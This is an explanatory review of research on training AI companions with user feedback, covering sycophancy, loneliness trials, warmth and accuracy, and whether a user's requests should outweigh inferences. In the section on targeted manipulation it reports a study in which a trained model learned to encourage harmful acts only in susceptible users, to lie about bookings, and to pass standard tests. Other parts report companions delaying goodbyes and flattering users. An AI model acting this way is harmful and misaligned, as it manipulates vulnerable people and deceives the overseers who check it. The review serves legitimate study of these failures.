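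OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help if OpenAI asks people some weeks later what they think of the advice they got. It would help much less if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people return, because the test users had returned more often to the version it withdrew.

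Ratings of Claude show a similar problem in a different product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to hold distorted beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because it's usually impossible to tell from a transcript whether the harm occurred. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare, and severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

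In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Topic could explain part of this, if people rate personal conversations more warmly than failed attempts to fix code. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI. But when users appeared to have acted on what the AI told them, they tended to rate the conversation poorly.

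One group of conversations shows why ratings might fall later. Users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and Claude supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions about when to send them. Users could understandably give a thumbs-up at that point, because they had what they asked for. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many others who regretted it may never have returned to say so, and their original thumbs-up would have stayed in the data.

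A reward model doesn't necessarily remove this error. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that on invented prompts it still sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more disempowerment potential.

### Learning whom to manipulate

If only a few people reward a harmful reply, a developer might expect the majority to outvote them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can instead learn to treat the few differently. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used simulated users in four settings:

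- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and honest reports of the failure tended to get poor ratings.
- Some users were undecided about a harmful action, and if the model persuaded them, they had a good experience and might give higher ratings afterwards.
- Users asking political questions rewarded agreement with their views.

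Williams and colleagues started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. It talked to the simulated users, who rated it. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, as good and bad examples, then repeated the process with the new model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy-like conversation, the trained model encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take a little heroin before a restaurant critic arrived. In the booking conversations, it claimed to have made reservations that didn't exist.

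At first, all the users were susceptible. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and gave the model a memory containing clues about each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. When two users gave identical accounts of shouting at their staff and family, the model offered help with anger to the one its memory suggested was independent, but told the one its memory suggested was gullible that they needed to assert their dominance.

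Ordinary tests would probably miss this. Among 1,000 users chosen at random, only about 20 would be susceptible, and the model couldn't recognise them in a test without memories. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy-like conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about reservations and instead began persuading people that they might not want to go.

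These results fit well with those of Zhang, Xie and colleagues, whose models became more validating towards everyone when they couldn't identify the users who wanted validation. In both studies, the policy learned to use whatever information it had about the user. A memory feature that helps a companion recognise when someone needs calm could equally help it recognise who will reward flattery.

It is uncertain how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users' behaviour into the simulation, the clues in memory were fairly obvious, and almost all of the training used user feedback as the reward. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta had real users and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and safety violations rose by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the reported results were averages, which can hide harm to a small group.

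### What do deployed companions appear to optimise?

Developers rarely publish their rewards, so outsiders have tried to infer them from companions' behaviour. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They analysed about 47,000 conversation turns with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question.

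The method gives every type of reply a value Q in each state. In simplified form:

probability of a reply type ∝ e^Q

If advice has a Q one unit higher than validation when users are distressed, the companion is about 2.7 times as likely to give advice as validation. Q also depends on the states that tend to follow each type of reply, so a reply can have a high Q because of where it leads the conversation.

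When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data combined many user-created characters. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 behaves as if rewarded for solving problems, and Replika as if rewarded for asking about them.

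That doesn't establish what either company trained for. Chu and colleagues call the result an "effective reward", which describes the combined effect of the model, its instructions and its safety filters. The inferred policies were also, overall, very close to a count of how often each reply type followed each state. A habit left over from early training would look the same as a goal the developer had chosen.

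A follow-up question is especially ambiguous because it may help the companion find out what someone needs, or it may keep them talking. Replika's questions look attentive in Chu and colleagues' data, but De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika tried to delay 31% of goodbyes. None of Chu and colleagues' seven categories is specifically for attempts to stop someone leaving, so both findings could easily be true of the same product.

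Chu and colleagues could follow only GPT-4.1 over time, using weekly conversations with 110 people. When users expressed internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week over four weeks. Replies that set boundaries, referred people elsewhere or challenged them became more common, but few of the additional replies actually challenged people. The mix of user states hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the decline in questions. Chu and colleagues regard this decline as a loss because questions may help people work through their distress. But a companion that remembers earlier conversations might need fewer questions by the fourth week, and the study didn't measure whether people felt better or worse.

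### Where behaviour corrects what users say

None of these studies trained one companion on users' statements and another on their reactions, so they don't directly show which makes the better reward. The evidence does suggest which errors each can fix.

Behaviour is most useful when a user's general statement no longer fits the situation. Suppose a user has set warmth to its highest level and then, on a stressful evening, writes, "Please just tell me what to say to her." That message should count for more than the setting because it is recent and specific, and the user took the trouble to write it. Similarly, if someone says goodbye twice, that should count for more than the length of the conversation, even if the length suggests they are enjoying it.

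Behaviour is much less helpful when people are wrong about what will make them feel better. Someone who wrongly expects comfort to calm them may also tap a heart on a comforting reply and come back for more the next evening. Their words and behaviour would agree, so a developer comparing the two would miss the mistake.

This makes it risky to reward a reply for a positive reaction. Negative reactions seem safer to use, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones, which also suggests that developers might do better to use behaviour mainly to withdraw rewards. A correction or a repeated goodbye could cancel the reward for the reply before it, while a heart would add little. But this can also mislead the model, because people react badly to some things they need to hear. Williams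 and colleagues' simulated users marked the model down for admitting that a booking had failed, and the model learned to lie.

Asking users again later can partly solve this problem. Someone may approve of a drafted message and regret sending it a few days later, so a rating collected after they have acted contains information that the first one couldn't. A developer could randomly assign calm or expressive replies when users describe something stressful, record whether they had to ask again, and ask them a few days later how things turned out, such as how a meeting with their manager went. Random assignment is needed because people who get calm replies in ordinary use may differ from those who get expressive ones. The follow-up would help distinguish users who left after one message because it helped them from those who gave up.

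## Do the replies users prefer leave them better off?

A user can still approve of a reply days later without being any less lonely. To find out whether the replies users like also help them, researchers have to measure both liking and benefit, preferably over several weeks and with random assignment. In the trials that did this, people usually preferred the warmer or more agreeable AI but were no better off. Some studies found benefits, mainly short-term relief from loneliness and gains from an app built around well-being exercises.

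### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. The trial had the same daily task, topics and number of participants (981) as Shi and colleagues' fourth study, but Fang and colleagues examined whether people became less lonely, not whom they would choose to talk to.

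The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three conversation topics, for nine conditions in total. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both.

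Random assignment allows comparisons between the conditions, but the differences were tiny. People with personal topics ended lonelier than those who could discuss anything (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but also less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who used either voice ended less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The analysis also adjusted for how long people talked each day, which depended partly on the condition. People talked for 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias a comparison, even between randomly assigned groups.

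The most worrying result is only a correlation. People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The finding that voice lost its advantages among heavy users has the same problem.

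### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Users' ratings of a companion mostly measure liking, while how often they come back may measure wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both, along with mental health. They found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that made its replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They added or subtracted this direction to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very friendly. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes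 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No detectable difference |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
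| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | No detectable difference |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference |

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the formal ones more so. Many training datasets contain ratings only from first conversations, so a developer who relied on one would overestimate how much users will value friendliness a month later.

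Wanting didn't decline in the same way. Over the month, participants became sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew slightly faster for people with relationship-seeking versions, even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern.

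The evidence that participants came to want the AI more is weaker than the evidence that they came to like it less. It rests on one question about sadness, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a paid daily task. The effect on their intention to seek AI companionship is more convincing because the analysis adjusted for their intention at the start.

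The evidence against an average health benefit is also fairly convincing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

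Users rated moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI highest and the most extreme version lower. But the moderate versions also produced the most attachment, so a developer who trained on these ratings would avoid the extreme and still end up with roughly the level of friendliness that people found hardest to give up.

### Feeling understood by an AI that agrees

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement rather than friendliness, using three versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When 500 people tried all three, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming version. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful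 advice.

In a separate three-week trial, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these versions or used none. Those who used the affirming version felt more understood and felt better after each conversation than those who used the neutral one. But by the end, they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional well-being was no different.

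Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an AI understood participants almost as well as the people in their lives did, those people seemed less understanding. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The drop in satisfaction was small, and they had planned that measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics on which agreement might be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday chat might have less effect.

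Following an AI's advice takes more commitment than liking a reply, but even so it is weak evidence of benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o, 75% said they followed its advice, but doing so didn't improve their well-being. The researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

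### When companions do help

The best-known evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which proposed that they do so by making people feel heard. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, but even an hour of it has value for someone alone at night.

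UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week University of British Columbia study of 296 first-semester students. The researchers randomly assigned them to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

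Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy in its replies doesn't explain the result. But students were more likely to offer care in return when talking to a person, and the researchers suspect that being able to give support helps people feel that they matter. If so, rewarding better replies can't fully solve the problem, because part of the benefit comes from what the user does for someone else.

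The students' behaviour was also a better guide to what helped them than participants' behaviour was in the other trials. Texting another student had helped, and the students who did it were the most likely to continue when the study ended. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

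A companion may also help more if its developer designs it to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish among US college students. Flourish is the app that never tried to delay a goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. Its AI coach talks to users and then leads them into short activities based on well-being research. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, students who had the app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with those who didn't. The trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the activities, and some of the improvement may have come from students expecting the program to help.

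### Who turns to a companion

Studies of existing users often link companion use to lower well-being. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, asked people their main reason for using character chatbots, such as productivity, entertainment or companionship. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The article's headline is stronger than a survey can justify, because unhappy people with few friends have more reason to look for a companion. The association would exist even if companions had no effect on well-being.

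*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot use then adds to their loneliness. Following people over time helps to establish which came first, but something else that changed during the year, such as a divorce or a worsening illness, could still have caused both.

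*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, analysed 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 people who used Replika in a 21-day trial and found no correlation between preference for the companion and well-being. With 52 people, though, a correlation has to be about 0.27 or stronger to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The thesis also found that negative self-talk and repetitive negative thinking were more common among users who liked the companion more, so a developer who treated satisfaction as a sign of well-being would misjudge these users.

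### What warmth can cost

A warm reply can also leave a user worse off if it is wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth makes errors more likely. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer, with expressions of empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies using supervised fine-tuning.

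The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models' on medical questions, 8.4 points higher on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, with other factors held constant, was 7.4 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

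To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had apparently kept their abilities but become less likely to contradict users. A developer who relied on standard tests would probably not notice this change.

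Suppose the user with the botched client report writes, "I feel awful. I think I have to resign before nine or they'll sack me without pay." A companion trained to sound warm may be more likely to accept the legal claim just when the user most needs somebody to question it. The tests used factual questions, though, and very few conversations with a companion contain one. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained their models by imitation and didn't reward accuracy alongside warmth, which a commercial developer could do. Their study shows that training for warmth alone can reduce accuracy, but not whether more careful training could keep a model both warm and accurate.

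### Asking after the consequences

If ratings collected at the time can mislead, a developer could ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this that doesn't require waiting, in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). After a user has talked to the AI and made a decision, another model simulates what happens next before an evaluator rates the conversation.

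The method addresses a problem with ratings given as soon as a conversation ends. Users have to guess how things will turn out, and the AI has just influenced that guess, so it can get a high rating by making them too optimistic. If the evaluator sees a consequence that the AI's claims can't change, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

Liang and colleagues mainly tested shopping advice, with a language model playing the customer during training. The customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K television, but only the AI can see which products have it. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. Otherwise the score is

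lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

so someone who pays £1,000 when a suitable television was available for £800 scores 0.8. The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met the requirement. They then tested both with 200 people.

| Result with human users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
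|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between a model that misled people and one that mostly didn't. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when users can't yet see the consequences. The same approach might work for some of a companion's advice. If the companion helps someone write an angry message to their manager, a simulator could produce the manager's reply before an evaluator rates the help.

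The outcome of emotional support is harder to simulate than the outcome of a purchase. Liang and colleagues can stop the AI from influencing the simulated result by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the AI says about it. But a companion's words are supposed to change how the user feels, so a simulator that predicts whether the user will be calmer in the morning needs those words in its prompt. The companion could again learn to write whatever produces a favorable prediction.

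The simulator would also need an accurate theory of what comforts people. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't give the AI a reason to deceive, because they don't depend on what the AI said. But recurring errors would still teach it the wrong lesson. For example, a simulator that always predicted relief after venting would reward a companion for encouraging people to vent, even when it didn't help. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long period, as they usually do in a friendship or a career.

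### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could measure how real users are doing weeks later instead of simulating them. The reward might be the fall in a user's loneliness score over a month. This measures something much closer to the companion's purpose, but the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

It also takes a lot of people, because so much else affects how lonely someone is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two companions, a trial needs roughly

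people in each group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week trial of affirming AI, requires about 390 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300. Small effects can matter when a companion has millions of users, but it would be very expensive to pay 12,600 people to talk to it for a month every time a developer changes the reward.

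Even a successful trial doesn't show which reply caused the outcome. Scoring a whole conversation once has the same problem, but it is much worse in a trial. If a user receives 20 replies an evening for 28 days, there are 560 replies that could explain a single change in loneliness. Randomly varying single replies and asking about the user's mood the next morning would make the cause much clearer.

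However, a better mood may not lead to lasting benefits. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood after conversations but not their health a month later, and Sam reduced students' negative mood but not their loneliness. It may be more practical to use long trials to check the quick measures. If a companion trained on next-morning mood left people less lonely after a month, the developer could use that measure with more confidence, and otherwise they would need a different one.

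### Criteria written by clinicians

Clinicians could instead write down what a good reply should do, so that an LLM judge can score it immediately. Suppose the user with the botched report writes, "I should just resign tonight, shouldn't I?" An invented rubric might give these points:

- 3 for acknowledging that the user is frightened
- 5 for questioning the decision to resign before the meeting
- 2 for offering to help them prepare
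- −4 for promising that everything will be fine

The reward is the total divided by 10, the highest possible score. A reply that sympathises and agrees about resigning earns 0.3. One that sympathises but suggests waiting until after the meeting earns 0.8, or 1 if it also offers to help with preparation. Unlike a month-long trial, the rubric scores each reply individually and immediately. It can also reward warmth and honesty together. In their study of warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose that developers train on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they say whether this would work is an open question.

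A rubric's main weakness is that it relies on an untested prediction about what will help. Clinicians have seen many people respond to support, so their predictions should be better than a crowdworker's, but most of that experience is with patients in treatment, not people chatting to an AI. Experts also disagree with one another, as Kumar and colleagues found. Clinicians' time is expensive, so a developer would probably pay them to write rubrics for a few thousand conversations and have a model write the rest, which might introduce new errors.

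Written criteria can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Confiding in AI* graded 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis, using a test based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The test reliably flagged replies that broke the rules in a crisis, but it was inconsistent when users were distressed without being in immediate danger, and it almost never flagged sycophancy. Clinicians might write better criteria than these general rules for an assistant, but any rubric that grades one reply at a time would have difficulty detecting that a user has had the same comforting conversation every night for a month.

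### Whose idea of well-being?

A developer who overrides users' ratings for the sake of their well-being may be imposing its own idea of a good life. The measures in these trials give some grounds for this worry. Someone who has stopped seeing a cruel parent scores lower on a scale of contact with family and friends. A scale of emotional dependence counts missing the chatbot as a problem, although few people would call missing a friend a symptom. Someone housebound by a disability might reasonably prefer depending on a companion to having none.

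The objection is weaker for scales on which people rate how they feel. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI used standard questionnaires on loneliness, anxiety, depression and general well-being. The answers are self-reports, as stated preferences are, but participants didn't have to explain what made them feel better or worse, and it was for such explanations that Nisbett and Wilson found self-reports unreliable. The developer's values still affect which scales count and how much an improvement in one offsets a decline in another.

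Rewarding ratings or return visits would also reflect the developer's values, because it treats immediate approval or continued use as what matters. In their earlier essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI can change people's goals, which developers usually assume are stable and exist before people meet the AI. They count protecting users' autonomy among the problems to solve, alongside long-term well-being. On that view, a companion that manipulated people into healthier habits would also be failing them.

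The measures can show that people who used one companion felt lonelier on average after a month than similar people who used another, but not whether a particular user would have been better off with a different reply. An average effect close to zero may also hide large benefits to some people and harm to others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent them from killing themselves. Their accounts don't prove that it did, but if even some are right, a companion with no effect on average loneliness could still be very valuable to a few of its users. To find out, a developer would have to study those users separately and follow them for longer than four weeks.

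## When should a user's explicit request outweigh an inference?

A trial can show which companion suits most people, but in a given conversation the user may say exactly what they want. The user with the botched client report might write "Just listen" even though the companion has inferred, from months of earlier messages, that this user calms down faster with a plan. The developer has to decide in advance whether the companion should follow the request or the inference.

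### The case for doing what the user asks

Users know things that never appear in the conversation. This user may have finished planning an hour ago and want company before bed, or may know that their manager hates prepared speeches. In the study by Suh and colleagues, for example, some people marked replies down for lacking things they had never asked for. A language model that tried to predict users' empathy ratings on a five-level scale got 48.7% right on average.

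Mistakes are also easier for users to correct when the companion follows their requests. A user who asks it just to listen may notice that this isn't helping and ask for something else. But if the companion overrides a sound request because of a mistaken inference, the user can only repeat a request it has already discounted. This argument is weaker for someone who vents every night without noticing that it doesn't help.

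Overriding people for their own good is also paternalistic. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force them to act differently. He did allow stopping someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. A companion nearly always has time to warn the user, so it can mention that planning seemed to help last week and let them decide.

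The objection has less weight here than in Mill's cases because unwanted advice isn't force. It has more weight if the companion hides what it is doing, for instance by agreeing to listen and then steering every reply towards a plan.

### The case for inferring what would help

Someone who is panicking may not know what would help, or may not be able to put it into words. Many people in that position don't ask for anything in particular. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, and found that 44% used it to vent and 19% asked for advice about their circumstances. A third turned to AI because they feared people would judge them, and 26% because they didn't want to be a burden. People with those fears might also ask a companion for less than they need.

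Some users value a companion that works out what they haven't said. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States. One said a chatbot had recognised the reasons behind their feelings without being told, which made them feel understood and less alone.

People may also ask for the wrong thing. In Batenburg and Das's experiment, participants liked comforting messages that didn't reduce their distress. Sarah Walker, who co-authored the research described in the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, says that concrete steps work better than general reassurance. A developer might therefore favour practical replies even for users who ask only for comfort, but a result that holds on average doesn't establish that a particular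 user needs a plan at that moment.

Inference is easiest to justify when the user hasn't asked for anything, because the companion has to guess and there is no request to override. Once the user has made a request, the companion needs a reason to think it knows better than they do.

### What happens when therapists honour preferences

*The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who received what they preferred had better outcomes than those who didn't, by 0.28 standard deviations. On the usual assumptions, the average client who got their preference did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

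The difference in dropout was clearer, with an odds ratio of 1.79. At that ratio, if 20 in 100 people dropped out of a treatment they wanted, about 31 in 100 would drop out of one they didn't want.

The findings of other meta-analyses agree more about dropout than about recovery. *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (Windle, Tee and colleagues, 2019) examined psychosocial treatments for people with a mental health diagnosis. *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence* (Eigenhuis, van Buuren and colleagues, 2024) covered 26 randomised trials for anxiety and depression. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

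| Meta-analysis | Effect on symptoms or outcome | Effect on staying in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | d = 0.28 | Odds of dropping out 1.79 times as high without the preferred treatment |
| Windle and colleagues | No significant effect | Risk of dropping out 38% lower with the preferred treatment |
| Eigenhuis and colleagues | d = 0.06, not significant | Odds of keeping to treatment 1.55 times as high when it took account of preference |
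| Johnson and colleagues | d = 0.17, for depression | Odds of dropping out 1.46 times as high without a choice or match |

Johnson and colleagues think differences in trial design probably explain the mixed results. Their calculations exclude trials that let people who refuse random assignment pick their own treatment, because those people may differ from the rest in other ways. Other trials record everyone's preference and then assign treatments at random. People who don't get the treatment they prefer may do worse because they are disappointed, even if the one they get would otherwise have suited them.

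A doubly randomised trial isolates the effect of choosing a treatment. Researchers randomly decide who gets to choose, then randomly assign treatments to everyone else. Of seven such trials for depression, three found that choice helped and four found no effect.

These results apply only partly to AI companions. Patients most often chose between antidepressants and psychotherapy, and they chose once, from options that clinicians already considered reasonable. A companion's user may change their request several times in an evening, and may ask for something no clinician would offer. Dropout also means something different, because leaving therapy early usually means missing treatment, while someone who stops using a companion may have started calling a friend instead.

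The closest comparison to "be warm" comes from Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues (2021), in *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy*. They asked 470 clients at a low-cost UK clinic what style of therapy they wanted, including whether they preferred warm support or focused challenge. The clients then saw trainees in one of five kinds of therapy, and supervisors rated which preferences each kind suited. Clients whose preferences matched their therapy did no better than the others.

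Clients who wanted challenge made more progress than those who wanted warm support, whichever therapy they received. Cooper and colleagues suggest that wanting challenge may be a sign of readiness to change. The clients who wanted support did no better in therapies that suited them less, so the result doesn't show that users who ask for warmth would be better off without it. The study also didn't assign clients at random or observe what therapists did in sessions.

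*Exploring the matching effect* (Falkenström, Igra and colleagues, 2025) followed 366 adults and 50 therapists. It looked at changes during therapy, which are more like adjusting to a request. When therapy moved towards what a client had originally said they wanted, the client tended to rate their working relationship with the therapist more highly. The links with later symptoms were inconsistent and depended on the activity and the phase of therapy.

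Honouring preferences thus seems to help the relationship more reliably than it helps symptoms, but that isn't evidence for overriding preferences. In most of these trials, people who didn't get their preference got a randomly chosen treatment, not one that a skilled therapist or an accurate model picked for them. Nobody has shown that a companion's inference would do better than the user's own choice.

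### A setting, a request and a correction

Companion users can state what they want in several ways, and a developer who treats them all as "preferences" will lose useful information.

A lasting setting, such as "be warm", covers situations the user hasn't met yet. OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to ChatGPT on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The controls were still there in October 2026, when *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) reported that most people had never opened them. A user whose warmth is set to "Default" may therefore have no view about how warm ChatGPT should be.

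OpenAI illustrates the warmth setting with a request for job interview tips, and the warmer reply begins "You've got this." Someone who chooses More after reading that example has agreed to encouragement before an interview, but may not have pictured the same tone after being laid off. Their chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories also affect the tone.

A request made now, such as "just listen", doesn't depend on predicting a future mood. OpenAI's guidance on personalisation similarly recommends custom instructions for stable preferences, such as tone, and the chat prompt for the task at hand. But a user who says "just listen" hasn't specified for how long. The request probably lapses when the user asks a question, and it almost certainly shouldn't still apply next month.

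A correction such as "stop giving advice" refers to a reply the user has just read. It is about something concrete, as were the PRISM participants' comments about length, which were more informative than abstract priorities for that reason. Its scope can still be unclear. The user may object to all advice, to advice about their manager, or to being told to go to bed.

The people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted control over when and how chatbots show empathy. Most wanted empathy in personal conversations but little or none when looking up facts or working. One wanted validation when venting, but thought it might be harmful for a chatbot to take her side against her husband. Another wanted the chatbot to tell them when they were wrong, as long as it was courteous. A third wanted questions first and suggestions later. Users couldn't express any of these wishes with a single warmth control.

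Cao and colleagues propose letting users choose how much empathy they want and then which parts of it, such as understanding or practical help. Users could apply the choice to one session, save it for a type of situation or make it the default. The study had 21 participants, all of whom had already found a chatbot empathetic, so it can't show how many people want such controls. Komando's report suggests that many wouldn't use them.

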